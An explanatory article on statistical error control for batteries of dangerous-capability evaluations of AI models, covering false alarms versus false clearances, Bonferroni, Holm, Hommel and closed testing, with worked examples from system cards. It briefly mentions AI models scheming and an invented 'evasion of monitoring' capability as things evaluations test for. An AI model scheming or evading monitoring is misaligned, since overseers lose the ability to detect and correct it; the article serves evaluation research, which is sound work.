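# Controlling false positives across many dangerous-capability evaluations: closed testing, stopping rules and their limits

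## What a capability battery decides and why many tests mislead

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as planning the production of a pathogen, breaking into a defended computer network or pursuing long projects without supervision. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, run many of these tests on each new model before releasing it. A battery is the full set of tests that a developer runs on one model for one decision. Any single test can mislead by chance, and the more tests a battery contains, the more likely it is that at least one will. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem and have worked on it for decades, mostly for medicine and genetics. Their remedies protect against different errors and have different drawbacks, and AI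 batteries do not always meet the conditions that the remedies require.

### From scores to safeguards

Several developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability that would carry intolerable risk without safeguards, such as being able to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), assessments play a similar role in every framework, establishing whether a model has reached any of the thresholds before the developer decides about safeguards or further development. Some frameworks list the safeguards each threshold requires, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains after mitigation.

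A developer who acts as soon as any one of many capabilities appears to exceed its threshold will act by mistake more often than the error rate of a single test suggests.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways to gather evidence. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer has already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment targets one ability, such as laboratory skill, that experts believe attackers need but lack. In a threat simulation, novices might attempt a large part of a harmful process in a safe form, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer compares the results. Relative assessments take days, while bottleneck assessments can take a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. Turning a score into a judgement about danger is one of the hardest steps, and developers often use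 human experts' performance as the threshold.

Two system cards, the documents in which a developer reports a model's test results alongside its release, give an idea of the size of a real battery. They are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards.) Both cards work with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need in order to develop a new one. For CB-1, Anthropic compares automated test scores with numerical bars of "notable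 capability":

| Evaluation | Bar | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.802 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.872 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | expert average, 0.221 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade synthesis screening | all 10 pathogens | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

For CB-2, Anthropic ran two further tests with the company Dyno Therapeutics. In the first, the model predicts and designs RNA sequences. The July card reports two scores for this test and compares each with two bars, the 75th percentile of 57 human participants and the best of them. The second test measures whether the model's own knowledge of viral shells beats a specialised protein model. Together with the four comparisons in the table, the four for RNA and one for viral shells bring the biology part of the July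 card to nine comparisons of a score with a fixed bar, or ten with the DNA test's second bar. These are in addition to five cyber evaluations and a separate assessment of automated AI research. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added sessions with human experts, whose ratings also varied. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero.

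Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may cross the CB-1 threshold and treats it, conservatively, as if it does. It therefore screens use in real time with classifiers, controls who may be exempt from them, runs a bug bounty, responds rapidly to jailbreaks and secures the model's weights against theft. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take real expertise to catch, but still applied the wider restrictions on dual-use biology that it had chosen for an earlier model, Mythos 5. Neither judgement rested on a single number. Much of this status carries over from one model to the next. The newsletter writer thezvi observed in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having passed whatever thresholds earlier models had passed, and as having missed those that the similarly capable Mythos had missed. Anthropic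 has since deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

Anthropic states no correction for the number of tests in either card's account of the CB-1 evaluations, or in the July card's account of the CB-2 evaluations. The September card gives 95% confidence intervals for the image-based virology questions and the DNA screening test, but each interval describes only the uncertainty of its own score.

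How much this matters depends on how close scores are to their thresholds, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 on a task with a threshold of 0.80. A change of test software can move a score by more than that margin. When Anthropic updated the image-based virology test, Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard these shifts as meaningful, and it is probably right, since both scores are far above the threshold of 0.221. The 0.802 would matter more if a decision depended on it alone, but it did little harm because Anthropic was already treating weaker models as CB-1.

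### A battery small enough to calculate

An invented battery with round numbers makes the statistics easier to follow. A developer tests one model on nine capabilities, three in each of three domains:

| Domain | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Biology | laboratory troubleshooting; acquisition planning; sequence design |
| Cyber | vulnerability discovery; exploit development; network intrusion |
| Autonomy | research engineering; resource acquisition; evasion of monitoring |

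Each capability has 100 tasks and the model makes one attempt at each, which comes to 900 attempts. The developer counts a capability as above its threshold if the model's true success rate exceeds 10%. The true rate is what the model would achieve over an endless supply of such attempts. The observed rate, out of 100, scatters around it. (Assume for now that the tasks are sound and the attempts independent.)

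A null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject. For exploit development, the null might be that the model's true success rate is 10% or lower. A developer that rejects this null reports the capability, and if the null is true, that report is a false alarm. The developer could instead start from the null that the rate is above 10%, and wrongly rejecting it would be a false clearance.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose the model solves 17 of the 100 exploit tasks. A model with a true solve rate exactly at the 10% threshold would solve 17 or more about 2.1% of the time, so the p-value is 0.021. If it had solved 14, the p-value would be about 0.12. The p-value is often misread as the probability that the model lacks the capability.

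Before testing, the developer sets the level of the test, which is the highest probability of rejecting a true null that they will accept. At a level of 0.05, the test rejects the null if the model solves 16 tasks (p-value 0.040) but not if it solves 15 (p-value 0.073). Because the number of solved tasks must be a whole number, the actual false-alarm rate at the threshold is 4.0% rather than exactly 5%.

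Power is the probability that a test rejects a null hypothesis that is false. If the model's true success rate on exploit tasks is 20%, double the threshold, it will solve 16 or more of the 100 tasks about 87% of the time. If the true rate is 15%, one and a half times the threshold, power drops to 43%, so the test would fail to flag the model more often than not. A hundred tasks are too few to detect differences of this size reliably.

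### Nine tests, then a hundred

Now suppose that all nine null hypotheses are true, so that the model is not over the threshold on anything, and that each test has exactly a 5% chance of a false positive. Each test then has a 95% chance of coming out right. If the tests are independent, the chance that all nine come out right is 0.95 multiplied by itself nine times, or about 0.63. The chance of at least one false positive is the remainder. For a number of tests *m* the formula is

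1 − 0.95^*m*

which gives about 14% for three tests, 37% for nine, just over half for fourteen and 99% for a hundred. With a hundred tests the developer should expect about five false positives. It would be odd to see none.

Those numbers rest on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that every capability sits right at the threshold. If all nine have a true rate of exactly 10%, the whole-number cut-off of 16 tasks gives a 31% chance of at least one false positive, rather than 37%. If the true rate were 5% on all nine, 16 successes out of 100 would be very unlikely, and the battery would almost never raise a false alarm. So 37% is close to a worst case, though a developer whose models improve steadily will at some point test one that is near the threshold on several capabilities at once. The second assumption is that the tests are independent. Results on related capabilities may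 well rise and fall together, since the same prompt format or software fault can affect several tests. Depending on how the errors are correlated, the chance of at least one false positive among nine can be anywhere from 5% (all nine err together or not at all) to 45% (no two ever err together).

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection among all the tests. In the example above, the FWER is 37% even though each test correctly keeps to its level of 0.05. That level limits the false-positive rate of each test separately, so a developer who reads nine results and acts on any of them needs to control the FWER as well.

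A procedure has weak control if it keeps the FWER at its level when every null is true, and strong control if it does so whichever nulls are true. Suppose the developer first pools all 900 attempts and tests at 0.05 whether the model does better than 10% overall, and tests the nine capabilities, each at 0.05, only if the pooled test rejects. When all nine nulls are true, a false alarm is possible only if the pooled test wrongly rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time, so the procedure has weak control. But suppose the model solves 60% of exploit tasks and exactly 10% of everything else. It will then solve about 140 of the 900 tasks, against the 90 expected under the pooled null, and the pooled test will nearly always reject, correctly. The developer then runs uncorrected tests on the other eight capabilities, with a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, so the procedure lacks strong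 control. The distinction matters in practice because developers expect to meet models with one real dangerous capability and eight absent ones.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is a more lenient measure, defined as the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. If the developer reports five capabilities and one report is wrong, the false share is 20%. The FDR is the average of this share over many hypothetical repetitions of the whole battery, counting the share as zero when nothing is rejected. A developer who holds the FDR at 5% accepts that about one report in twenty will be wrong in the long run. When every null is true, every rejection is false, so the share is either zero or one and the FDR equals the FWER. When some capabilities are above the threshold, controlling the FDR permits more mistakes than controlling the FWER.

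### Tests that nobody counts

The number *m* in the formula is easy to underestimate. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological evaluations on several snapshots of the model from different points in training and reported the highest score for each evaluation. This was meant to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability, which makes sense if missing a danger is worse than taking a needless precaution. But it also gave the model several chances to cross each threshold. In the invented battery, a capability at exactly 10% has a 4.0% chance of reaching 16 solved tasks in one snapshot and about a 12% chance in the best of three. Over nine capabilities with three snapshots each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about two in three.

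Thresholds can also change. In the July card, the DNA screening test signalled "high concern" if a model evaded all screening methods for at least one pathogen. In the September card, a model had to meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on all methods. Neither model reached even the "low concern" threshold, so the change did not affect either result. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more serious complaint. It argues that Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold from helping threat actors to replacing world-leading specialists, and that a model's failure to reach the new threshold does not show whether it reached the old one. In statistical terms, the null hypothesis changed, so an error-rate guarantee for the new claim does not apply to the old one.

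### What reporting standards ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria, drafted with comments from 23 outside experts, and a report can earn full, half or no credit on each. Several criteria concern chance error. The developer should give the number of test items and, if it used only part of a longer test, explain how it chose them. It should report a suitable statistic, such as the mean or maximum score, with a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty, and the number of runs. For full credit, it must also state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability and whether it defined those ranges before or after running the test. In one example, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, counts as strong evidence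 that expert laboratory skill is absent, while a higher score only calls for more testing.

The standard's checklist has no criterion for correcting for multiple tests or for reporting the total number of tests behind a decision. This gap is understandable because most criteria apply to one evaluation at a time, whereas the problem arises across evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues also cover only the quality of reporting, not of the evaluations themselves, so a report can earn full credit even if its battery has a 37% chance of a false positive. They do help indirectly by asking developers to report results under alternative testing conditions, partly to discourage cherry-picking, and to disclose what evidence would falsify their overall conclusions and whether they registered it in advance.

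The Frontier Model Forum also mentions error margins, adequate sample sizes and preregistration, in which a developer writes down its questions, scoring rules and statistical analysis before the assessment starts. Some developers sometimes do this, and the Forum sees it as a guard against "fishing" for particular results. But it warns that preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because evaluators often discover an experiment's faults only while running it. That worry is fair for protocols in a young field, but it applies less to a list of which tests count towards which threshold. Every correction for multiple testing needs at least that list.

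## Choosing which error to control

A developer can test each capability in the hypothetical battery in two directions, using the same 100 attempts and the same 10% threshold. In the first test, which can be called the alarm test, the null hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at most 10%, so a false positive is a false alarm. In the clearance test, the null hypothesis is that the rate is at least 10%, so a false positive is a false clearance. The developer can report either result in a system card as "p < 0.05", although the two tests control opposite errors.

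### Why a missing alarm is not a clearance

Suppose the model solves 12 of the 100 exploit tasks. An alarm requires at least 16, so the developer cannot reject the alarm test's null (p = 0.30). The developer cannot clear the model either, because the observed rate is above the 10% threshold and the clearance test gives a p-value of 0.80. If the developer reports only "no significant evidence of dangerous exploit capability", readers may wrongly take that to mean the capability is below its threshold.

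A developer who treated every missing alarm as a clearance would clear a model with a true rate just above 10% about 96% of the time, a model at 15% more than half the time, and a model at 20% about 13% of the time. The alarm test's level of 0.05 limits only false alarms, not how often such models are cleared.

The US drug regulator, the FDA, warns drug companies in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) that failing to reject a null does not make it true, since the sample may have been too small. Halsey (2025) reports in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that around half of scientific papers make this mistake by treating a non-significant result as no effect. One remedy he describes is the equivalence test, which reverses the null. A biologist who wants to show that a deer's heart rate is about the same in two activities first fixes the smallest difference that would matter, say 10 beats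 a minute, and then tries to reject the claim that the real difference is at least that large in either direction. A capability clearance needs to test only one direction, because a model far below the threshold is not a concern.

The choice of null also affects whether a developer benefits from testing less. With ten tasks instead of 100, an alarm at the 0.05 level requires four successes, and a model with a true rate of 20% would fail to trigger it 88% of the time. If the absence of an alarm counted as clearance, a developer could get more clearances by running fewer tasks. The clearance test removes that incentive, because a model given too few attempts cannot pass even if it never succeeds.

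### How many attempts a clearance takes

The exact test uses the binomial distribution directly. If the model solves *k* of *n* tasks, the p-value for clearance is the probability that a model at exactly 10% would solve *k* or fewer:

P(X ≤ *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(*n* − *i*), summed over *i* from 0 to *k*

Models with higher success rates are even less likely to score so low, so the threshold is the worst case. With no successes, the sum reduces to 0.9^*n*, which is 0.052 for 28 attempts and 0.047 for 29. Clearing one capability at the 0.05 level therefore takes 29 attempts with no successes. If the developer wants to make nine separate clearance claims, a Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests. This lowers the level to about 0.0056 and raises the requirement to 50 attempts per capability.

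Allowing some successes requires more attempts, but gives a safe model a better chance:

| Successes allowed | Attempts, one claim at 0.05 | Attempts, nine claims with Bonferroni | Chance that the one-claim plan clears a capability with a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 50 | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 70 | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 88 | 88% |
| 3 | 76 | 105 | 93% |
| 4 | 89 | 121 | 97% |

The 29-attempt plan requires few attempts, but a model at a fifth of the threshold fails it almost half the time. The developer must choose a row before testing. If a developer plans for 29 attempts, sees one success and then extends the test to 46, the maximum false-clearance rate rises from 5% to 7.2%.

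With the battery's 100 tasks, the developer can clear a capability if the model solves four or fewer (p-value 0.024) but not if it solves five (0.058). Combined with the alarm cut-off of 16, this gives three possible verdicts:

| True success rate | Cleared (0–4 solved) | Inconclusive (5–15) | Alarm (16 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 44% | 56% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 2% | 94% | 4% |
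| 15% | under 0.1% | 57% | 43% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | 13% | 87% |

*RISED* (2026), a framework for checking healthcare decision systems before deployment, also uses the verdicts pass, fail and inconclusive. A result is inconclusive whenever its confidence interval straddles the threshold. How the developer handles an inconclusive result matters as much as the test. If they apply safeguards unless the capability is cleared, the clearance test governs the decision. If they release the model unless there is an alarm, the alarm test governs it, and they release after every inconclusive result.

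A developer can report the same clearance as an upper confidence limit, the highest true rate that the test does not reject. Four successes in 100 trials give a one-sided 95% limit of 8.9%, and five give 10.2%. With no successes, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the limit as 1 − γ^(1/*N*), where *N* is the number of trials and γ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The limit is more informative than the count alone. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, a check for false admissions found none among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. That met the protocol's preset tolerance of 20%, but it would not clear a capability with a 10% threshold.

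Exact tests matter at these sample sizes. Many evaluations use error bars based on the central limit theorem, which treats an average as normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) found that these error bars are usually far too small on small datasets. With no successes, the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width. With six successes on 100 tasks, it gives an upper limit of 9.9%, which would clear the capability. The false-clearance rate at the threshold would therefore be 11.7%, more than double the intended level.

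All these figures hold only if the attempts are independent. Benchmark makers often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that fails one prompt from a template tends to fail the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 100 exploit tasks came from ten templates with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 53 independent tasks. The correction is an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean record more likely to occur by luck.

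The unit of counting can also mislead. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, although the model had answered each prompt five times. Readers can calculate the harm rate per prompt from those figures but not the rate per response, which matters because users receive responses.

### Clearing all nine at once

Suppose the developer wants to make only one claim, that the model is below the threshold on every capability. The natural rule is to declare the model clear only if it passes all nine clearance tests. This rule needs no correction for multiple testing.

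The argument comes from quality control. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considered a buyer who will accept a product only if it meets several standards. His example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as tear strength, colourfastness and flammability. The null hypothesis is that the fabric falls short on at least one standard. The buyer tests each property at the 0.05 level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the null is a union of nine ways to fall short.

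Suppose the model is above the threshold on at least one capability, say exploit development. The developer can declare the whole model clear only if the exploit test clears it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other eight tests to clear it as well cannot raise that probability, so the chance of wrongly clearing the whole model is also at most 5%. This holds even if the nine tests are not independent.

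The error rate is usually well below that limit, which is why *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), a work on planning experiments with several outcomes, describes the test as conservative. But Berger showed that, under mild conditions, the error rate reaches the limit in the worst case, when one property barely fails its standard and all the others are excellent. For the battery, that is a model at 10% on exploit tasks and near zero on the rest, and the whole-number cut-off gives a false-clearance rate of 2.4%. A model at 10% on two capabilities would pass both tests only about once in 1,800 batteries if the tests are independent.

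None of this helps a developer who reports an alarm as soon as any one of nine tests is positive. As Berger points out in Berger and Senn (2014), *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, the individual tests must then use stricter significance levels than the overall procedure.

Claims about single capabilities need a correction even when they are clearances. If the true success rate is 10% on all nine and the developer clears each capability with four or fewer successes, the chance of at least one false clearance is about 19%, assuming independence. With a Bonferroni correction, the cut-off falls to two successes and the chance drops below 2%. Developers are most tempted to skip the correction when the model passes eight tests and fails one, and they want to apply safeguards only to the capability it failed. That plan relies on eight separate clearances, and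 the guarantee for the whole model doesn't cover any of them. Alternatively, the developer could clear whole domains. It could require all three biology tests to pass before clearing biology, and correct only for the three domain claims. The cut-off would then be three successes per capability.

Safe models often fail when they must pass all nine tests. A model with a true rate of 2.2% on every capability passes any one test 93% of the time, but if the tests are independent it passes all nine only about 52% of the time (0.93⁹). A model with a true rate of 5%, half the threshold, would pass all nine less than once in a thousand batteries. To have an 80% chance of clearing that model, the developer would need between 350 and 400 tasks per capability. Positive correlation between the tests would improve the odds, but the 2.2% model's chance of passing all nine could never exceed 93%.

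Drug trials face the same loss of power. For some diseases, the FDA expects a drug to show an effect on two outcomes, such as a migraine patient's pain and their most bothersome other symptom. If two independent tests each have 80% power, the power to show both effects is only 64%. The agency recommends larger trials and advises companies to think carefully before using more than two such outcomes. It has rejected proposals to compensate by relaxing each test's level to 0.06 or 0.07. The same objection applies to the battery, because in the worst case a looser level for each test becomes the level for the whole model.

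### Negative findings in published evaluations

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026, listed for ICML) argues that evaluators readily show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot do it at a rate that matters for policy. The paper treats a negative capability claim as a clearance test, where the null hypothesis is that the model's true success rate is at or above a safety threshold. It derives exact tests and power curves for a fixed number of independent attempts, and also offers a sequential version that can stop early and Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several capabilities.

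The paper applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The evaluators ran too few attempts to have a good chance of establishing that a capability was absent, even if it was. This does not mean that the models had the capabilities. The paper's abstract names neither the evaluations nor the thresholds, which matter a great deal because the required number of attempts is roughly inversely proportional to the threshold.

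Kaur's audit of eight public test suites shows how steep that growth is. The suites mostly measure how often a model produces harmful output, not whether it has a capability, but the same arithmetic applies. If a model's true harm rate is 1%, a suite must have at least 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful output below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are that large. At a rate of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995 prompts, and the largest suite has 2,100. At that rate, AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful prompts, would elicit no harmful output 59% of the time. Kaur assumed these harm rates rather than measured them, so the audit assesses the size of the suites, not the safety of any model.

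Readers often cannot check a published evaluation's power. *Power* here is close to what medical researchers call sensitivity, the share of real cases that a test detects. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) found it hard to infer from real reports. One of its examples is the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which tested models for scheming, the covert pursuit of their own goals. Apollo's reports typically gave the percentage of responses that showed the behaviour in each family of tasks, which does not show how often the test would detect a model capable of scheming.

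### Weighing a missed danger against a needless safeguard

The usual 0.05 level comes from fields where a false positive is the error people most want to avoid. The FDA limits false positives because it wants few false favourable conclusions about drugs, and a company that hopes to sell a drug has to show that it works. For a dangerous-capability battery, the favourable conclusion is that the model is below its thresholds. A developer who copies the 0.05 level from medicine but makes "no dangerous capability" the null therefore limits false alarms rather than false favourable conclusions, and puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects a danger.

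Generic drugs are a closer comparison. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, explain that regulators in the United States and Europe approve most generics on evidence that they are practically equivalent to the brand-name product. A trial too small to find a difference does not meet that requirement.

The consequences also favour controlling false clearances over false alarms. After a false clearance, a model that can help make a biological weapon may be deployed without the safeguards meant for it. A false alarm leads to extra testing, delay and restrictions that a safe model did not need. Correcting for false alarms also makes missed dangers more likely. If the developer applies a Bonferroni correction to the nine alarm tests, the cut-off rises from 16 successes to 19, and the chance of missing a capability at twice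 the threshold rises from 13% to 36%. That trade may be sensible if an alarm leads to drastic action, but it is a poor one if the alarm only prompts further investigation.

Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, objected altogether to using significance tests to declare two drugs equivalent. He argued that this is a decision, not purely an inference, and that a method that weighs the losses gives seriously different answers. Kaur applies similar reasoning to AI. If *L* is the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, the developer should deploy only if the odds that the model is unsafe, given the results, are at most 1/*L*.

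For one capability in the battery, suppose that an unsafe model would solve 10% of tasks and a safe one 5%, that the two are equally likely beforehand, and that a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a delay. Each failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.90/0.95, so it takes 86 consecutive failed attempts to bring those odds down to 1:100. With a prior probability of only 10% for the unsafe model, 45 would be enough. Under the significance test, 29 would be enough in either case, however bad a false clearance is compared with a delay.

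Lindley's objection is sound in principle, since there is no special reason to use 0.05 for a catastrophic risk. But a developer with a product to release would be choosing the prior probability and deciding how bad each error would be, and outsiders could dispute both endlessly. A fixed error level is cruder but easier to audit. A reasonable compromise is to set the level based on how bad the two errors are relative to each other, then publish that level before testing starts.

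Strict control of false clearances also burdens legitimate researchers, because a rule that clears a safe model only half the time will impose many needless restrictions on biology questions. *Safety Cases* (2024) expects arguments from inability to scale poorly in any case, because systems that can automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. Such a model will rightly fail the clearance test, and its developer will have to rely on safeguards.

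However large the sample, the clearance test bounds the success rate only under one set of prompts and tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. Someone may later get more out of the same model with better software around it. To allow for this, *Safety Cases* calls for a large margin of safety. For instance, the developer could clear capabilities against a 5% threshold when the real concern starts at 10%. With 100 tasks, the stricter threshold would lower the cut-off from four successes to one, and the chance of clearing a capability with a true rate of 2% from 95% to 40%.

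False clearance is the first error to control when deciding whether to release a model without extra safeguards. This decision rests on a single claim about the whole model, so it needs no correction for multiple testing. If the model fails the test of that claim, the developer still has to work out which capabilities are present and which safeguards to apply. This requires many separate claims, and therefore a correction that loses as little statistical power as possible.

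## Closed testing and the corrections built on it

The Bonferroni correction applies the same strict threshold to every capability in the battery, even when the results leave no doubt that some of the nine nulls are false. Rejecting a false null is not a false positive, so part of that strictness is unnecessary. Closed testing is a general method for removing the unnecessary strictness while keeping strong control of the FWER, and several standard corrections are special cases of it.

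### The closure principle

Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel set out the closed testing principle in *On Closed Testing Procedures with Special Reference to Ordered Analysis of Variance* (1976). The developer first chooses, for every possible group of capabilities, a valid test at the 0.05 level of the joint hypothesis that every null in the group is true. They then reject the null for a single capability only if the tests reject every joint hypothesis that includes it.

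The proof takes a few lines. Let *T* be the set of nulls that are in fact true, and suppose the developer wrongly rejects one of them. Under the rule, this can happen only if the tests rejected every group containing that null, and *T* is one of those groups. But the joint hypothesis for *T* is true, so its test rejects with a probability of at most 0.05. Hence

P(any false rejection) ≤ P(the test of *T* rejects) ≤ 0.05

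If *T* is empty, there is nothing to reject wrongly.

The developer doesn't need to know which nulls belong to *T*. They test every group, including *T*, and the test of *T* bounds the error of the whole procedure whichever nulls are true. The argument doesn't assume that the capabilities are independent, although a particular joint test may need such an assumption to be valid. It applies to both alarms and clearances, and to tests on data that are still accumulating, provided each joint test remains valid whenever the developer looks at the data.

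### Three capabilities, seven joint hypotheses

Take only the cyber domain and the alarm test. Suppose the model solves 18 of 100 tasks on vulnerability discovery (V), 17 on exploit development (E) and 14 on network intrusion (N). The p-values are 0.010, 0.021 and 0.124. Three capabilities form seven groups, counting each capability on its own. To test a group with the Bonferroni method, the developer multiplies its smallest p-value by the number of capabilities in it and rejects if the result is at most 0.05:

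| Joint hypothesis: the model is at or below 10% on | p-value of the joint test | Rejected at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| V, E and N | 3 × 0.010 = 0.030 | yes |
| V and E | 2 × 0.010 = 0.020 | yes |
| V and N | 2 × 0.010 = 0.020 | yes |
| E and N | 2 × 0.021 = 0.041 | yes |
| V | 0.010 | yes |
| E | 0.021 | yes |
| N | 0.124 | no |

Vulnerability discovery and exploit development each appear in four of the seven rows, and the tests reject all four in both cases, so the developer can report both capabilities. The developer can't report network intrusion because the test on its own row does not reject. With an ordinary Bonferroni correction at the same FWER, each p-value would be compared with 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and the developer could report only vulnerability discovery.

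### Holm's procedure and Hommel's

The developer can get this result without writing out the table. Every group that contains the smallest p-value has it as its minimum, so the largest of these groups is the hardest to reject, and the developer only needs to compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*. If it passes, only the groups without it still matter for the second smallest p-value. These have at most *m* − 1 members, so the second limit is 0.05/(*m* − 1), the third is 0.05/(*m* − 2), and so on until a p-value fails. This is Holm's procedure, from 1979. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) gives it as a famous example of a sequential method, in which rejecting some hypotheses can make it easier to reject the rest.

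Holm's procedure rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, and like Bonferroni it is valid under any dependence between the tests. But a Bonferroni joint test uses only the smallest p-value in a group, which is a weakness when several results are moderately strong. Suppose the model had solved 17, 17 and 16 of the cyber tasks. The smallest p-value would be 0.021, above the first limit of 0.017, so Holm's procedure would reject nothing, although each result would be significant if tested alone.

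The Simes test makes use of the other p-values. For a group of *s* capabilities, the developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and rejects the joint hypothesis if, for any rank *j*,

p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ *j* × 0.05/*s*

With scores of 17, 17 and 16, the second smallest p-value is 0.021 and its limit is 0.033, so the test rejects the joint hypothesis for all three. It also rejects the joint hypothesis for each pair and each single null hypothesis, so the developer can report all three capabilities.

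Simes proposed his test for a single overall hypothesis, and it was not obvious how to use it to test individual hypotheses. Hommel (1988), in *A stagewise rejective multiple test procedure based on a modified Bonferroni test*, solved this by applying the Simes test to every joint hypothesis in a closed procedure.

The Simes test, unlike Bonferroni, needs a condition on how the p-values depend on each other. It is valid if the p-values of the true nulls are independent, or if they have a property called positive regression dependence. Under this property, a higher p-value for one true null never makes high p-values on the other capabilities less likely. Formally, a set of possible results is "increasing" if raising any p-value never takes a result out of the set. For each true null, the probability that the results fall in any given increasing set must not decrease as that null's p-value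 rises. Without any condition on dependence, the false-positive rate of a Simes test on nine capabilities could reach 0.05 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9), or about 14%.

The condition is plausible for most batteries, since related scores tend to rise and fall together. It could fail if the model had a fixed amount of computing time for the whole battery, because using more of it on one capability would leave less for the others. A developer who cannot rule out this trade-off should use Holm's procedure.

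### Avoiding 511 tests

With *m* capabilities there are 2^*m* − 1 joint hypotheses, which is seven for three capabilities, 511 for nine and more than a million for twenty. Holm's procedure reduces the work to at most *m* comparisons. Hommel's also has a shortcut, because for any group size the hardest group to reject is the one with the largest p-values. The developer looks for the largest *k* at which the Simes test fails to reject the group with the *k* largest p-values. If there is no such *k*, they reject every null. Otherwise they reject each null whose p-value is at most 0.05/*k*. A developer who weights biology more heavily than autonomy, or uses different kinds of test for different groups, may lose these shortcuts.

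The power the procedures recover depends on how many nulls are false. For three situations, the table gives the chance that the developer reports everything there is to report, with 100 tasks per capability and independent results. In the clearance column, the model's true rate is 2% on eight capabilities and far above the threshold on the ninth.

| Correction | Alarm on one capability at 20%, the rest far below threshold | Alarms on all nine capabilities at 20% | Clearing the eight safe capabilities |
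|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 29% | 66% |
| Bonferroni | 64% | 2% | 4% |
| Holm | 64% | 22% | 54% |
| Hommel | 64% | 29% | 66% |

When only one capability is present, closed testing gains nothing, because the other eight nulls are true and the correction must account for all of them. In the other two columns it recovers most or all of the loss. The clearance column is for a developer who wants to apply safeguards only where the model failed. Bonferroni nearly always fails to clear at least one safe capability. Holm's procedure clears every safe capability more than half the time, while keeping the chance of any false clearance below 5%.

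Closed testing also supports claims about groups. Suppose the model solves 18 tasks on each of the three cyber capabilities and ten or fewer on each of the other six. Hommel's procedure cannot reject the null hypothesis for any single capability, since that would take 19 solved tasks. But the Simes tests reject the joint hypothesis for every pair of cyber capabilities, and for every larger group that contains such a pair, which implies that at most one of the three cyber nulls is true. The developer can therefore report, at the same 5% level, that the model exceeds the threshold on at least two cyber capabilities, but not which ones. That may be enough to justify safeguards for the whole domain.

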